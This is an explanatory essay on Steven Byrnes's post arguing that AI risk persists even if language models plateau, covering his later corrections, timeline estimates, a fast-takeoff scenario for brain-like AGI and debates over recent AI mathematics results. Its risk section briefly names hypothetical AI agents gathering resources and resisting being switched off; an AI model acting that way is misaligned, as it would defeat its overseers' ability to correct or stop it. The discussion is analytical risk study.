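# Steven Byrnes's "AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective"

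## What does the post argue, and what does "plateau" mean in it?

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* is a question-and-answer essay that Steven Byrnes published on 27 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Byrnes argues that someone who expects the technology behind ChatGPT to fall short of transforming the world can still have good reason to fear AI. A physicist by training, he works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, focusing on the algorithms of the brain. He regards AI that works like a brain as a threat to prepare for rather than a goal, and in 2026 he compared his position to that of someone who works on earthquake safety.

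The post appeared six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and five weeks after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Public debate about dangerous AI had largely become a debate about chatbots, and some people who thought chatbots were overrated concluded that the danger was overrated too. Byrnes agreed with them about chatbots but thought their conclusion was plainly mistaken. He addressed five questions in turn: what an "LLM plateau-ist" is, whether a plateau would make worry about AI foolish, what people who work on AI risk believe, whether a plateau would put powerful AI decades away, and what it would mean for the proposed pause.

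### The vocabulary

A large language model (LLM) is an AI that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, and then train further. Predicting text is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to output what the humans in its data did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts, and developers train it with rewards based on the results. When a computer can check those results automatically, as with the answer to a math problem, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers now use a lot of it to train LLMs. Byrnes calls an algorithm consequentialist if it chooses or reinforces actions because of what they lead to. Continual learning means that a system makes lasting changes to what it knows as it works. Notes that an LLM keeps in its context, the temporary text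 it has in view during a task, don't count.

In the 2023 post, Byrnes uses one threshold for AI, transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would radically change the world. In later writing he prefers two others, AGI and superintelligence (ASI). He uses AGI to mean AI that can figure out new domains and carry out large projects without human help, as people can. ASI figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AI that works by the same learning principles as the human brain, with RL and planning at its centre. Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods, as distinct from using more computing power or data. Takeoff is the passage from AI that seems unimportant, or roughly human-level, to superintelligence. The 2023 post has no account of takeoff, and when a commenter asked about its speed, Byrnes replied that the subject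 was off-topic there.

### Six categories and a definition

Byrnes drew a diagram that sorts the possible forms of TAI into categories lettered A to F. *Summaries of top forum posts* (2023), a weekly digest, explained that TAI might come from an LLM, from something similar to LLMs or involving them, or from a quite different algorithm. A and B are both LLMs, and new algorithms matter least in A. C is broad, and Byrnes expected it to include many possibilities that had never occurred to him. Beyond C, D and E differ in whether the system runs on deep neural networks, the many-layered networks that underlie LLMs. Byrnes remarks that brains have neural nets, but not deep ones. His argument does not depend on F.

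The post defines an LLM plateau-ist as someone who thinks that A and B, and usually C, will level off in capability before they reach TAI. A footnote offers a weaker version, in which LLMs only need to slow down enough that some other kind of AI gets there first. Byrnes counted himself a plateau-ist and gave his weights without defending them. He put low weight on A and B, mainly for theoretical reasons, and low weight on C, though he was nervous about ruling out such a broad class. He gave F negligible weight. He thought E was most likely, and suspected that he was the only full-time researcher on existential risk from AI (the risk that it kills everyone or ruins the future for good) who took E seriously at all. He thought the difference between D and E mattered little for safety. He works on model-based RL, in which a system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan towards what it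 finds rewarding, and an AGI of that type could appear in C, D or E.

Some plateau-ists have a theory of what TAI requires and think LLMs are not built to do it. Others found the LLMs of the day unimpressive and calculated that the world will run out of data or computing power before better ones reach TAI. Byrnes is in the first group, but he declined to make his case in public, partly because a correct account of what LLMs lack might help someone build the AI he fears. He did not assume that LLMs short of TAI would be harmless. In the comments, he allowed that LLMs might be strong enough to overthrow humanity without being the most powerful kind of AI. He didn't expect this to happen, but he wasn't confident enough to tell others to stop preparing for it.

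He also used the categories to criticize his colleagues. His impression, from reading and conversation rather than a survey, was that many people who worked on AI risk would say, if asked, that half or more of their probability lay outside C, but talked and acted as if all of it lay in A to C, often in A alone. His charitable explanation was that danger from LLMs would be more urgent and easier to work on. His uncharitable one was that people did not believe what they professed.

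### From "LLMs will fall short" to "AI is safe"

The central argument starts from the claim that transformative AI is possible. Byrnes thinks this is obvious, but he offers an existence proof for anyone who disagrees. He says it will eventually be possible to run brain-like algorithms on computer chips, as insightful as any human and a hundred times faster, in trillions of copies with trillions of remote-controlled robot bodies. The point doesn't depend on the trillions, because if the brain works by computation, then some algorithm does what the brain does.

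People will also keep trying to build it. If LLMs are missing something, researchers will look for what is missing, and methods that barely exist today have time to mature.

The arguments that AI is dangerous long predate LLMs. They apply to agents that pursue goals, whether or not those agents work by next-word prediction. One common argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Another is goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from what its makers wanted once circumstances change.

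So if LLMs fall short, TAI is delayed, for a length of time that Byrnes thought nobody could forecast, but that doesn't make AI safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that TAI carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe whether it is reached through LLMs or by another route. If someone's confidence in the LLM route drops from 80% to 10%, the overall risk is still one in five. It falls only if the other routes are safer, or if some of the lost confidence goes to the possibility that nobody ever builds TAI.

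The argument gives no new reason for worry to a reader who never accepted the older case for danger, and Byrnes refers such readers to other writings. He also made a stronger claim in passing, that he would be slightly less worried if he believed A-type systems were enough for TAI. A commenter asked why an unknown algorithm should not turn out to be easy to control. Byrnes replied that he was comparing LLMs with brain-like AGI, or more broadly AGI with RL at its core, rather than with an unknown algorithm. He thought that more RL by and large makes an AI less safe. The stronger claim therefore depends on his forecast of what comes after LLMs, and a plateau-ist who expects something else can reject it. The central argument requires only that the successor will not be much safer than LLMs.

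### Rao and Constantin

Byrnes named two writers who, in his view, had failed to separate "AI may kill everyone" from "and that AI will be an LLM".

One is the essayist Venkatesh Rao, who in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* accepts ordinary engineering fears about AI, like those people have about bridges and toxic chemicals, but dismisses any special fear of AI as philosophical nonsense. He argues that a special fear makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In his view, text scraped from the internet is not about anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the world, so a model that learns from it, such as GPT-3, cannot develop the sense of a self facing a world. A machine with a location and a body to look after might develop that sense. Byrnes thinks Rao ends by treating the need for robot bodies as a triumphant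 conclusion, when the obvious reply is that people will then build AIs with robot bodies.

Byrnes reads Rao too quickly. Rao calls a robot body one route among others, and allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGoZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and has no body. He also doesn't think the better route leads anywhere soon. He puts the chance of reaching an AI that would need special "alignment" at about the chance of discovering that ghosts are real. Byrnes had first made his criticism in a LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, where he admitted that he "kinda skimmed" the essay. But he did find a real gap, because Rao hardly argues for those odds.

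In the same discussion, Byrnes drafted a question asking Rao whether he thought that nobody would ever build such embodied AIs, that they would not want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to. Another reader posted it on Rao's blog, and Rao answered. He conceded that "forever" is a long time, but said that any AI with a full experience of the world would pose problems within normal engineering risk management, closer to coping with sharks or a virus. He also denied that a hundred times more computation gives a hundred times more power to act. He thought that this power levels off and that humans are already near the ceiling. His reply is substantive, whether or not he is right about the ceiling, and it has nothing to do with LLMs. Rao rejects the older case for danger itself, so he is a poor example of someone who infers safety from the weakness of language models.

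The charge fits Sarah Constantin better. In "Why I am not an AI doomer", from April 2023, she agreed, as Byrnes quotes her, that AGI is possible in principle, that by default it "kills us all", and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disputed that this would happen soon and through scaling LLMs. Byrnes thought she should have picked another title, and her later account supports him on the main point. About a year afterwards, in *Rethinking AI*, she wrote that she no longer stood by the post as written, and that it had rested mostly on doubt that the machine-learning models of the day were on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence. By then she expected the industry to eventually create minds as fully intelligent as ours.

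Constantin did not mention Byrnes, but one of the beliefs she gave up bears directly on his argument. She had assumed that the AI field was cliquish, that departing from the prevailing approach would be career suicide, and that nobody would fund anyone who tried. Someone who believes this can logically conclude that we are safe if LLMs are weak, because nobody would build a successor. She later judged the assumption false, partly because of large investments in AI-trained robots. She added that she had given little serious thought to what AGI would do once it existed and had no solid opinion on it, so her 2023 agreement about the danger may have been less firm than it looks when quoted.

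### The 2026 correction

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the top of the post saying that he basically stood by it, except for the word "plateau", which he called a poor choice that came from sloppy thinking. He compared LLMs to chess engines, which keep improving but will never take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats the version before it. He wrote that he should have described a school of thought which holds that LLMs may or may not keep improving at some things, but will always be bad at other things that are important enough to keep LLMs from ever becoming TAI.

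He allowed that one could still speak of a plateau in a special sense. If a test is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine will stick at 50% however strong its chess becomes. That limit comes from the examiner's mix of questions, because the engine shows no ceiling on the chess puzzles and no progress on the trivia.

The correction changes what the position predicts. In 2023 the definition implied that capability curves would flatten, and the footnote about rival routes assumed that LLMs would either plateau soon or "win the race". The new wording is compatible with rapid improvement on every current test, provided that those tests leave out the things that matter. This makes the position harder to refute, and it is up to plateau-ists to name the missing abilities. The new wording also fits only some plateau-ists, because those who expected the world to run out of data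 or computing power were predicting a flat curve.

The term "LLM" has also needed clarifying. An early commenter objected that it lumped together three separate claims. The first is that scaling up the existing recipe will never produce AGI. The second is that a transformer (the network design behind current LLMs) will never get there by learning to predict text, though it might with other data or another objective. The third is that a language model built as a transformer will never get there, though one with a different design or training process might. The commenter thought the distinction mattered because which interventions make sense depends on which claim is true. A second commenter replied that he more or less believed all three.

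A reader made a similar complaint in June 2026, telling Byrnes that nobody cares whether LLMs in their original form reach AGI, because the obvious path is LLMs plus a great deal of RL in varied settings. Byrnes answered that the term "LLM" now includes RLVR. When people in 2026 talk about future LLM progress, they mean more and better RLVR, along with more data, more parameters and more computation at the time of use, and he expects all of these together to fall short of proper superintelligence. This is a stronger claim than doubting text prediction alone. In the 2023 comments he had named RL as something dangerous AI would need, but had set aside the RL that LLMs then received, from human feedback, as a mere finishing step. He has never published a full case for the stronger claim, and said in the 2026 exchange that he does not plan to.

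## Has the progress of language models refuted the premise?

The 2023 post assumes its premise without defending it. Byrnes has since published parts of his case in posts, comments and interviews, but he withholds the rest, so neither critics nor sympathetic readers can know whether he has a better argument than the ones he has published. Still, the published parts fit together. He thinks that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating people, that what they learn on the job cannot accumulate the way human knowledge does, and that LLMs left to themselves would therefore never build a science.

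### Where the ability comes from

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation explains far more of what LLMs can do than RLVR does. One reason is that in pretraining a model gets feedback on every word of the text, while in RLVR it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the answer was right. Byrnes estimates that if RLVR took up half of the computing power used in training, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information. He first presented this as a point about capabilities, but reworded the heading to refer to information content after a reader asked why companies would spend a fifth of their computing power on something so inefficient.

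The rewording matters because the amount of information in something is a poor measure of its importance. Another commenter noted that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for hardly matters, though it takes some information, while a general reasoning skill might take little information and matter enormously. Byrnes doesn't deny that RLVR makes models much better at what companies care about.

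In his most precise version, Byrnes counts "bits of selection". If training raises the chance of solving a problem from p to q, it contributes log2(q/p) bits, which is the number of times the chance doubled. The key evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR. The earlier model could generally solve the problems that the RLVR-trained model could, given up to about 1,000 tries. That suggests a chance of roughly one in 1,000 per try, and log2(1000) is about 10. Byrnes compares this with an invented figure for imitation. Suppose a model that outputs random words has one chance in 10^100 of solving the problem, and imitation raises that to one in 10^3. Imitation then contributes log2(10^97), or about 322 bits, and RLVR adds the last 10.

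*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) disputes this, reporting that after longer RL training, models solved problems on which the base model failed however often it tried. Byrnes doubts that the paper proved this, and notes that its graphs stop at 256 attempts. He offers another explanation. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 10^-20, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If RLVR raises each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

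This is a good answer to Liu and colleagues, but it means the figure of 10 bits no longer holds. Going from 10^-20 to 36% is a gain of about 65 bits, and the gain grows with the length of the task. Byrnes replies in a footnote that a random model's chance would also be far lower on such a problem, so imitation still contributes most. That is true, but it is little help in predicting what LLMs will be able to do. A model that is reliable over twenty steps, or two thousand, can finish work that its predecessor never could, whether or not any single step is new.

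Byrnes warns that these studies used open models and are old by the standards of the field. His working view, taken from an interpretability paper co-written by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, is that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, such as backtracking or trying another strategy. He is open to the idea that longer RL does more. The claim about imitation therefore plausibly explains how LLMs gained their current abilities, but it doesn't establish a limit on their future ones.

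### Knowledge in the weights and notes in the context

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) gives the argument for a limit. An LLM's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns on a job has to be kept in its context. Byrnes accepts that a longer context or a better filing system helps a model keep track of information. He denies that either can give the model new ways of thinking, and remarks that no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

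Byrnes proposes training an LLM on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. To produce each word, an LLM passes its context through a fixed number of layers, and information can't travel from a later layer back to an earlier one. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to work through all of this from scratch, as the model must do for every word. A human student's brain would change as she studied, so after some weeks she would find the same page easy to read.

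One commenter objected that an LLM can write down what it has worked out and start the next pass from those notes, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of a chain of reasoning. Byrnes answered that the notes are just like another textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model without the background. The commenter thought that RL might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, even if the process was messy and inefficient. Byrnes concedes that an LLM with a scratchpad could in principle carry out any computation. His claim is about what training will produce in practice, which neither of them can settle by reasoning, and nobody has run the experiment.

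Byrnes doubts that LLMs can pick up the ability to learn by imitating the writing of people who were themselves learning. He imagines training a model to imitate another program as it teaches itself the Atari game Breakout, from random play to competence, and then freezing the model's weights. He expects the model to copy the play it has seen but not to go on improving past the other program, because it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what that program does by changing its weights millions of times.

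A reader cited a paper that seemed to show imitators learning to learn. Byrnes replied that the imitator had only picked up the teacher's tricks. He asked for a simple test in which the training data ends well before the teacher has mastered the game, to see whether the imitator keeps improving. The reader admitted misreading the paper's main graph but still thought another of its results might hold up.

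### The sealed box

Byrnes brings these arguments together in a thought experiment. Starting thousands of years ago, humans invented language, science and the modern economy without any outside source of training data. He asks what would happen if millions of LLMs spent thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore and no new data from outside. He thinks they would not keep building on their own discoveries as humans did. He has also used a shorter version in response to the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes expects that real geniuses sealed in a datacenter for a century would come out with entirely new fields of science, and that LLMs would not.

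If the LLMs' weights stay frozen, the result follows from the argument about context. But human progress came from each generation teaching the next, not from one brain learning for millennia, and a reader suggested that one LLM could likewise prepare the training data for its successor. Byrnes thinks this would also fail because the model would make mistakes, train on them, become more confident in them, and get dumber over time.

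A language model can't learn from a large sample of its own output if the sample is drawn at temperature 1, the setting at which the model draws words with exactly the probabilities it assigns to them. If p is the model's probability distribution over texts, training searches for the distribution q that makes the sampled texts least surprising on average. That average surprise equals the entropy of p, which training cannot change, plus the divergence of q from p, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The model starts with q equal to p, so it is already at the minimum. Byrnes first said that such training would make a model collapse onto the words it already rated most likely. When a reader pointed out the mathematics, he agreed that this happens only at temperatures below 1, where sampling exaggerates the differences between the model's probabilities and every further round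 exaggerates them more.

If a proof checker then discards every sample that fails, and a share P passes, the survivors follow a new distribution, which is p(x)/P for texts that pass and zero for all others. The model no longer predicts its training data perfectly. The new distribution diverges from the model's by exactly log2(1/P) bits, so if one proof in a thousand passes, the model has about 10 bits to learn. This matches the RLVR calculation because RLVR also pushes a model towards the part of its own output that passed a check. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual formulation of RL for LLMs is so simplified that it doesn't quite need the machinery of RL. The new information comes from the checker. An experiment can also provide new information, because its result rules out predictions to which the model had given substantial probability.

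If no sample passes, there is nothing to train on. But a model that learns from problems it can sometimes solve may also improve on harder ones, so that a proof it would have found once in a billion tries now turns up once in a thousand. The next round of training can start from the improved model, and the calculation doesn't set a limit on how long this can continue.

When a reader pointed to a system that trains itself in this way, using the proof-checking language Lean, Byrnes answered that humans did mathematics long before proof assistants existed. He then left the discussion, saying that time would tell. His answer shows that humans can tell good mathematics from bad without a proof assistant, but not that LLMs would fail in the box. A proof checker is a program, so LLMs that can write software could write one without outside help. His claim that a closed system of LLMs cannot improve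 itself therefore looks weak for mathematics. It is stronger for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a definition is worth having or a problem is worth ten years of work. On those questions, a model that trains on its own judgement could well entrench its errors.

Many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI have this route in mind. The reader who in June 2026 called LLMs plus RL the obvious path imagined RL growing from about 20% of training computation to 80% or 95%, with many varied environments, some requiring long conceptual reasoning. Byrnes can't dismiss this as impossible in principle, since one of his favourite examples is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go by playing against itself for a few days. But he disputes that verifiable rewards alone will let LLMs master a field far from anything humans have thought about. In his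 post on imitation, he said that he could recall no demonstration of this and that the question was still open.

### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes was asked early in 2026 whether LLMs had gone further than he expected. He said he had never held a strong view, but that if he had been forced to guess, he supposed he would be surprised. He added that LLMs struggle more the further they get into territory no human has covered, a claim that was severely tested in the following months.

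In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been published in mathematics' top journal if humans had done it alone. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra followed. OpenAI then published solutions to ten problems whose main results, by its account, had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems its model had failed to solve.

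The unit distance and Jacobian results are both counterexamples, but Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* also lists a proof, which Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, obtained with an LLM. It settled another problem posed by Paul Erdős, who also posed the unit distance conjecture. This counts against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

Byrnes says that mathematicians who study the unit distance proof learn something new only in the way that one learns a stranger's name, because they can fit it into concepts they already have. MAA's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* supports him, saying that the model worked with strategies mathematicians had already explored and succeeded because it assumed Erdős was wrong and put in the effort to apply them. Byrnes was less sure about the Jacobian result, because nobody had published the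 model's reasoning. Monash Lens describes the earlier proofs as novel combinations of ideas from different areas of mathematics, and says that the Jacobian counterexample appears to be of a different nature.

Nobody had solved these problems before, so Byrnes's remark was wrong if "novel territory" means questions that no human has answered. His defence works only if "novel" means that new concepts are needed. A commenter argued that most mathematical discovery is a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this is true of a small enough step, but that over two centuries the steps add up to whole new fields. He had already allowed that an LLM with all the relevant background might come up with a concept as deep as schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. But he thinks it could not play with the concept for months and build on it with everything held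 in context. These results don't refute that part of his view, because a list of solved problems doesn't measure whether an LLM can do this.

### Will LLMs invent their own successor?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes disputed that LLMs will discover the new paradigm he thinks superintelligence needs. Many researchers would agree that a new paradigm is needed but say that LLMs will find it. Byrnes expects LLMs to help as search engines and software libraries do, and he repeated in 2026 that they will always be worse than humans at this kind of research. He also thinks that who makes the discovery matters little for safety, though it does matter for timing.

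In the same post, Byrnes responded to people who say that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. He compared the missing paradigm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers. Nobody had found that proof either, he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize offered for years, perhaps because it was elegant but hard to find. A critic can reply that if the missing idea in AI is like a missing proof, AI may be able to help find it, since AI has now settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

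The analogy is imperfect because a new paradigm, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, is not an exact statement. But Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers playing with toy models. Those experiments take little compute, and a program can score many of them. RLVR works best under these conditions. Another commenter added that AI research may have plenty of easy discoveries left that don't require a conceptual leap as large as linear algebra.

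The evidence from research is mixed. Willison describes how Anthropic spent $100,000 on having its model Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, and prompted it for hard findings rather than easy ones. The model found some, and it is hard to think of that as the work of a better search engine, but people chose the question. In his post on continual learning, Byrnes points to experts at the frontier of their fields who report that LLMs get confused by sufficiently innovative work and fall back on concepts from their training data. Those reports fit his view, but they also fit the view that LLMs will overcome the weakness within a year or two. His comparison with software libraries already looks too dismissive, but his claim that LLMs will not originate the next paradigm remains untested.

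### How much better do brains learn?

Byrnes is confident that a better paradigm exists partly because people need so little data to learn. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most of this advantage is an illusion, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and dealing with objects, and driving lessons add only a little to that. The post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer tell ladders from monsters by sight. With the main cues masked, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2.

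Byrnes agreed that comparing thirty hours with billions of miles is unfair. But he pointed out that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If one existed, he said, someone would have used it. He also observed that people blind from birth are just as intelligent as others, even though vision, by his rough recollection, makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. This is a strong point against explaining people's intelligence by how much they see.

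The critic accepted that some algorithmic ideas are still missing but expected them to resemble current methods. The critic also gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. Byrnes conceded that the rival view is coherent. On that view, a brain is something like an enormous LLM with a hundred trillion parameters, though he thinks neuroscience counts against it. So the gap is smaller than the popular comparisons suggest, but part of it is real. That part shows that something remains to be discovered, but it leaves open whether LLM developers can find it by extending their current methods.

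### What could count against him

Some of Byrnes's claims can be reconciled with almost any LLM success. One reader told him that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out LLMs doing eight hours of expert programming, since a programmer has to learn an unfamiliar codebase along the way. Byrnes replied that this shouldn't count as learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. He has said much the same about Olympiad problems, which are new each year but resemble tens of thousands of published ones. Perhaps he is right in both cases. But if he judges whether a task resembles the training data only after an LLM has succeeded at it, he can attribute any success to that resemblance. Present results also can't refute his belief, stated in *Foom & Doom 1*, that LLMs will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not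 ever", since only superintelligent LLMs could do that.

Byrnes has made other predictions that could be proved wrong. One concerns the linear algebra experiment, which needs only a carefully filtered dataset and enough money to train a model. He has also guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He expects that no LLM, whatever its later training or supporting software, will ever write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

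## How soon would a different kind of AI arrive, and with what warning?

If LLMs never become transformative AI, the date depends on when somebody invents another kind of AI that does. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes, a plateau-ist himself, thought transformative AI would not arrive in 2023 and probably not in 2024, and that plateau-ists should be steadily less sure about later years. He thought they could not be very confident that it was more than 10 or 20 years away, because the field had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, and in the next 20 researchers could invent a new method, refine it and scale it up.

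In June 2025, Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He repeated the figures in June 2026, adding that it might also take less than 5 years or more than 25. Because he expects LLMs to help this research only as ordinary software tools do, he assumes business as usual and reasons from loose historical analogies.

Byrnes answers people who find five years too soon by pointing out that LLMs did not exist before 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023. Their developers had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts along the way, and he thinks the next paradigm will need neither. He also argues that 25 years is not too long, because a good idea can go undiscovered for decades. His example, in the 2023 comments, was belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes asked why nobody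 had published it in 1962. A commenter suggested that it had little use before computers, but Byrnes thought a 1960s mainframe could have run it. He also doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, based on what he sees of current research.

Byrnes spends little time on whether AGI is 5 or 25 years away, because he thinks people should prepare for both. Even if it is 25 years away, he reckons he is more likely to die from superintelligence than from all other causes combined.

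### If LLMs fail, does that buy time?

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thought that AGI would be further away if LLMs failed, since people expect it soon only because LLMs have done so well. The commenter argued that neuroscience is an old field that has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, and that the failure of LLMs would not mean we were one simple insight away from finding it. The commenter called this "a big sigh of relief".

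Another commenter replied by pointing to the falling price of computing. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030, so if AGI takes many experiments on that scale, researchers can now afford to run them. Even so, this commenter gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if LLM progress fizzles. The two nearly agreed in the end, because both put some weight on AGI needing far more computing than a lifetime's worth, closer to what evolution used.

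The blogger Scott Alexander reached a more urgent conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), which he wrote for people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far off. He applied Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so he expected another advance of that size in about nine more, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010, he expected a wait of sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it would come within five.

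These figures fit a simple formula. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within the next s years is s/(s + t). With t = 9, the chance is 9/18 after nine years and 3/12 after three. With either of Alexander's two starting points, the chance that the wait falls between 5 and 25 years is only about 37%, so Byrnes is more confident than the formula justifies when he says "probably".

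The rule is crude because it uses only the date of the last advance and assumes that the next one of that size will be enough for AGI. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years, from 1967 to 2010. He replies that the number of researchers keeps growing, which makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Still, his essay shows that "AGI needs a new paradigm" is a poor reason to be confident that AGI is far off.

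Alexander expects the big laboratories to stay with LLMs for as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, and then progress from where LLMs left off, at the same rate, whereas Byrnes expects a sharp break.

### The scenario of 2025

*Foom & Doom 1* gives the account of takeoff that the 2023 post left out. It starts from Byrnes's view that brains have a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he thinks LLMs lack. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works,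 and their simulations are still rudimentary. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

A commenter doubted that the cortex learns so differently from current AI. The commenter cited Beren Millidge, whom they described as a neuroscientist and who has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Several newer network designs also match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. If that is right, the cortex shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that researchers have missed a much better method.

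Byrnes expects a single AGI design to learn whatever it needs. An ordinary person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without a research project first. Byrnes thinks an AGI would pick up robotics or industrial design in the same way.

He also expects it to need very little computing power. He guesses that developers could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. Byrnes doesn't give a cost, but at the commenter's price this comes to about $13,000. He thinks researchers would in practice use about ten H100 data-centre chips. If each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, training would take 23 days at full speed, or about two months at a more realistic 40%. Even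 if the AI needed a human lifetime's 3 × 10^23 operations, training would cost about $200,000, which thousands of organisations could pay.

His most unusual estimate is that superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work once the new paradigm stops looking irrelevant. He says the same stage takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which LLMs come to automate AI research. LLMs get a quick start from imitating people, but a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. So Byrnes thinks any obstacle between it and superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't. Once it can do those things, developers can add neurons, run it faster or let many copies pool what they learn. If they get stuck, they can search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for how the brain solves the problem.

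Byrnes allows zero to two years for a system to go from unremarkable to superintelligent. Two years is how long 15 people would need to do 30 person-years of work. At the low end, a single training run would be enough, perhaps within a week. He expects training to adult level to take a couple of weeks, about 500 times faster than a person who takes 20 years to grow up. A group with a long lead and good secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would add months at best.

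He therefore doubts that anyone will deploy the new AI before it is superintelligent. Its developers would not need revenue to pay for computing, and an engineer could always do more good by improving the system than by turning it into a product. The developers might not even use it much themselves.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI's rate of improvement as the effort and skill that go into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think that the difficulty is high and rising, but that AIs that do AI research will raise the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once someone has the right paradigm. He argues that an AI could only become excellent at AI research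 through an ability that carries over to every other field, so the disputed step to general ability would already have happened by then.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in a comment that he expects weak and expensive versions of any new paradigm to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He expects this even if the new paradigm has a simple core, because a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet developing them took years of research.

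Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. His estimate starts when it first does something impressive that LLMs cannot do, and he thinks the weak versions will come before that point. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each useful, so the brain may combine some 20 separate innovations. On this view, researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre AGI, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI with essential parts missing would not impress anyone. He may be right, but his argument doesn't rule out a useful AI with half of the parts.

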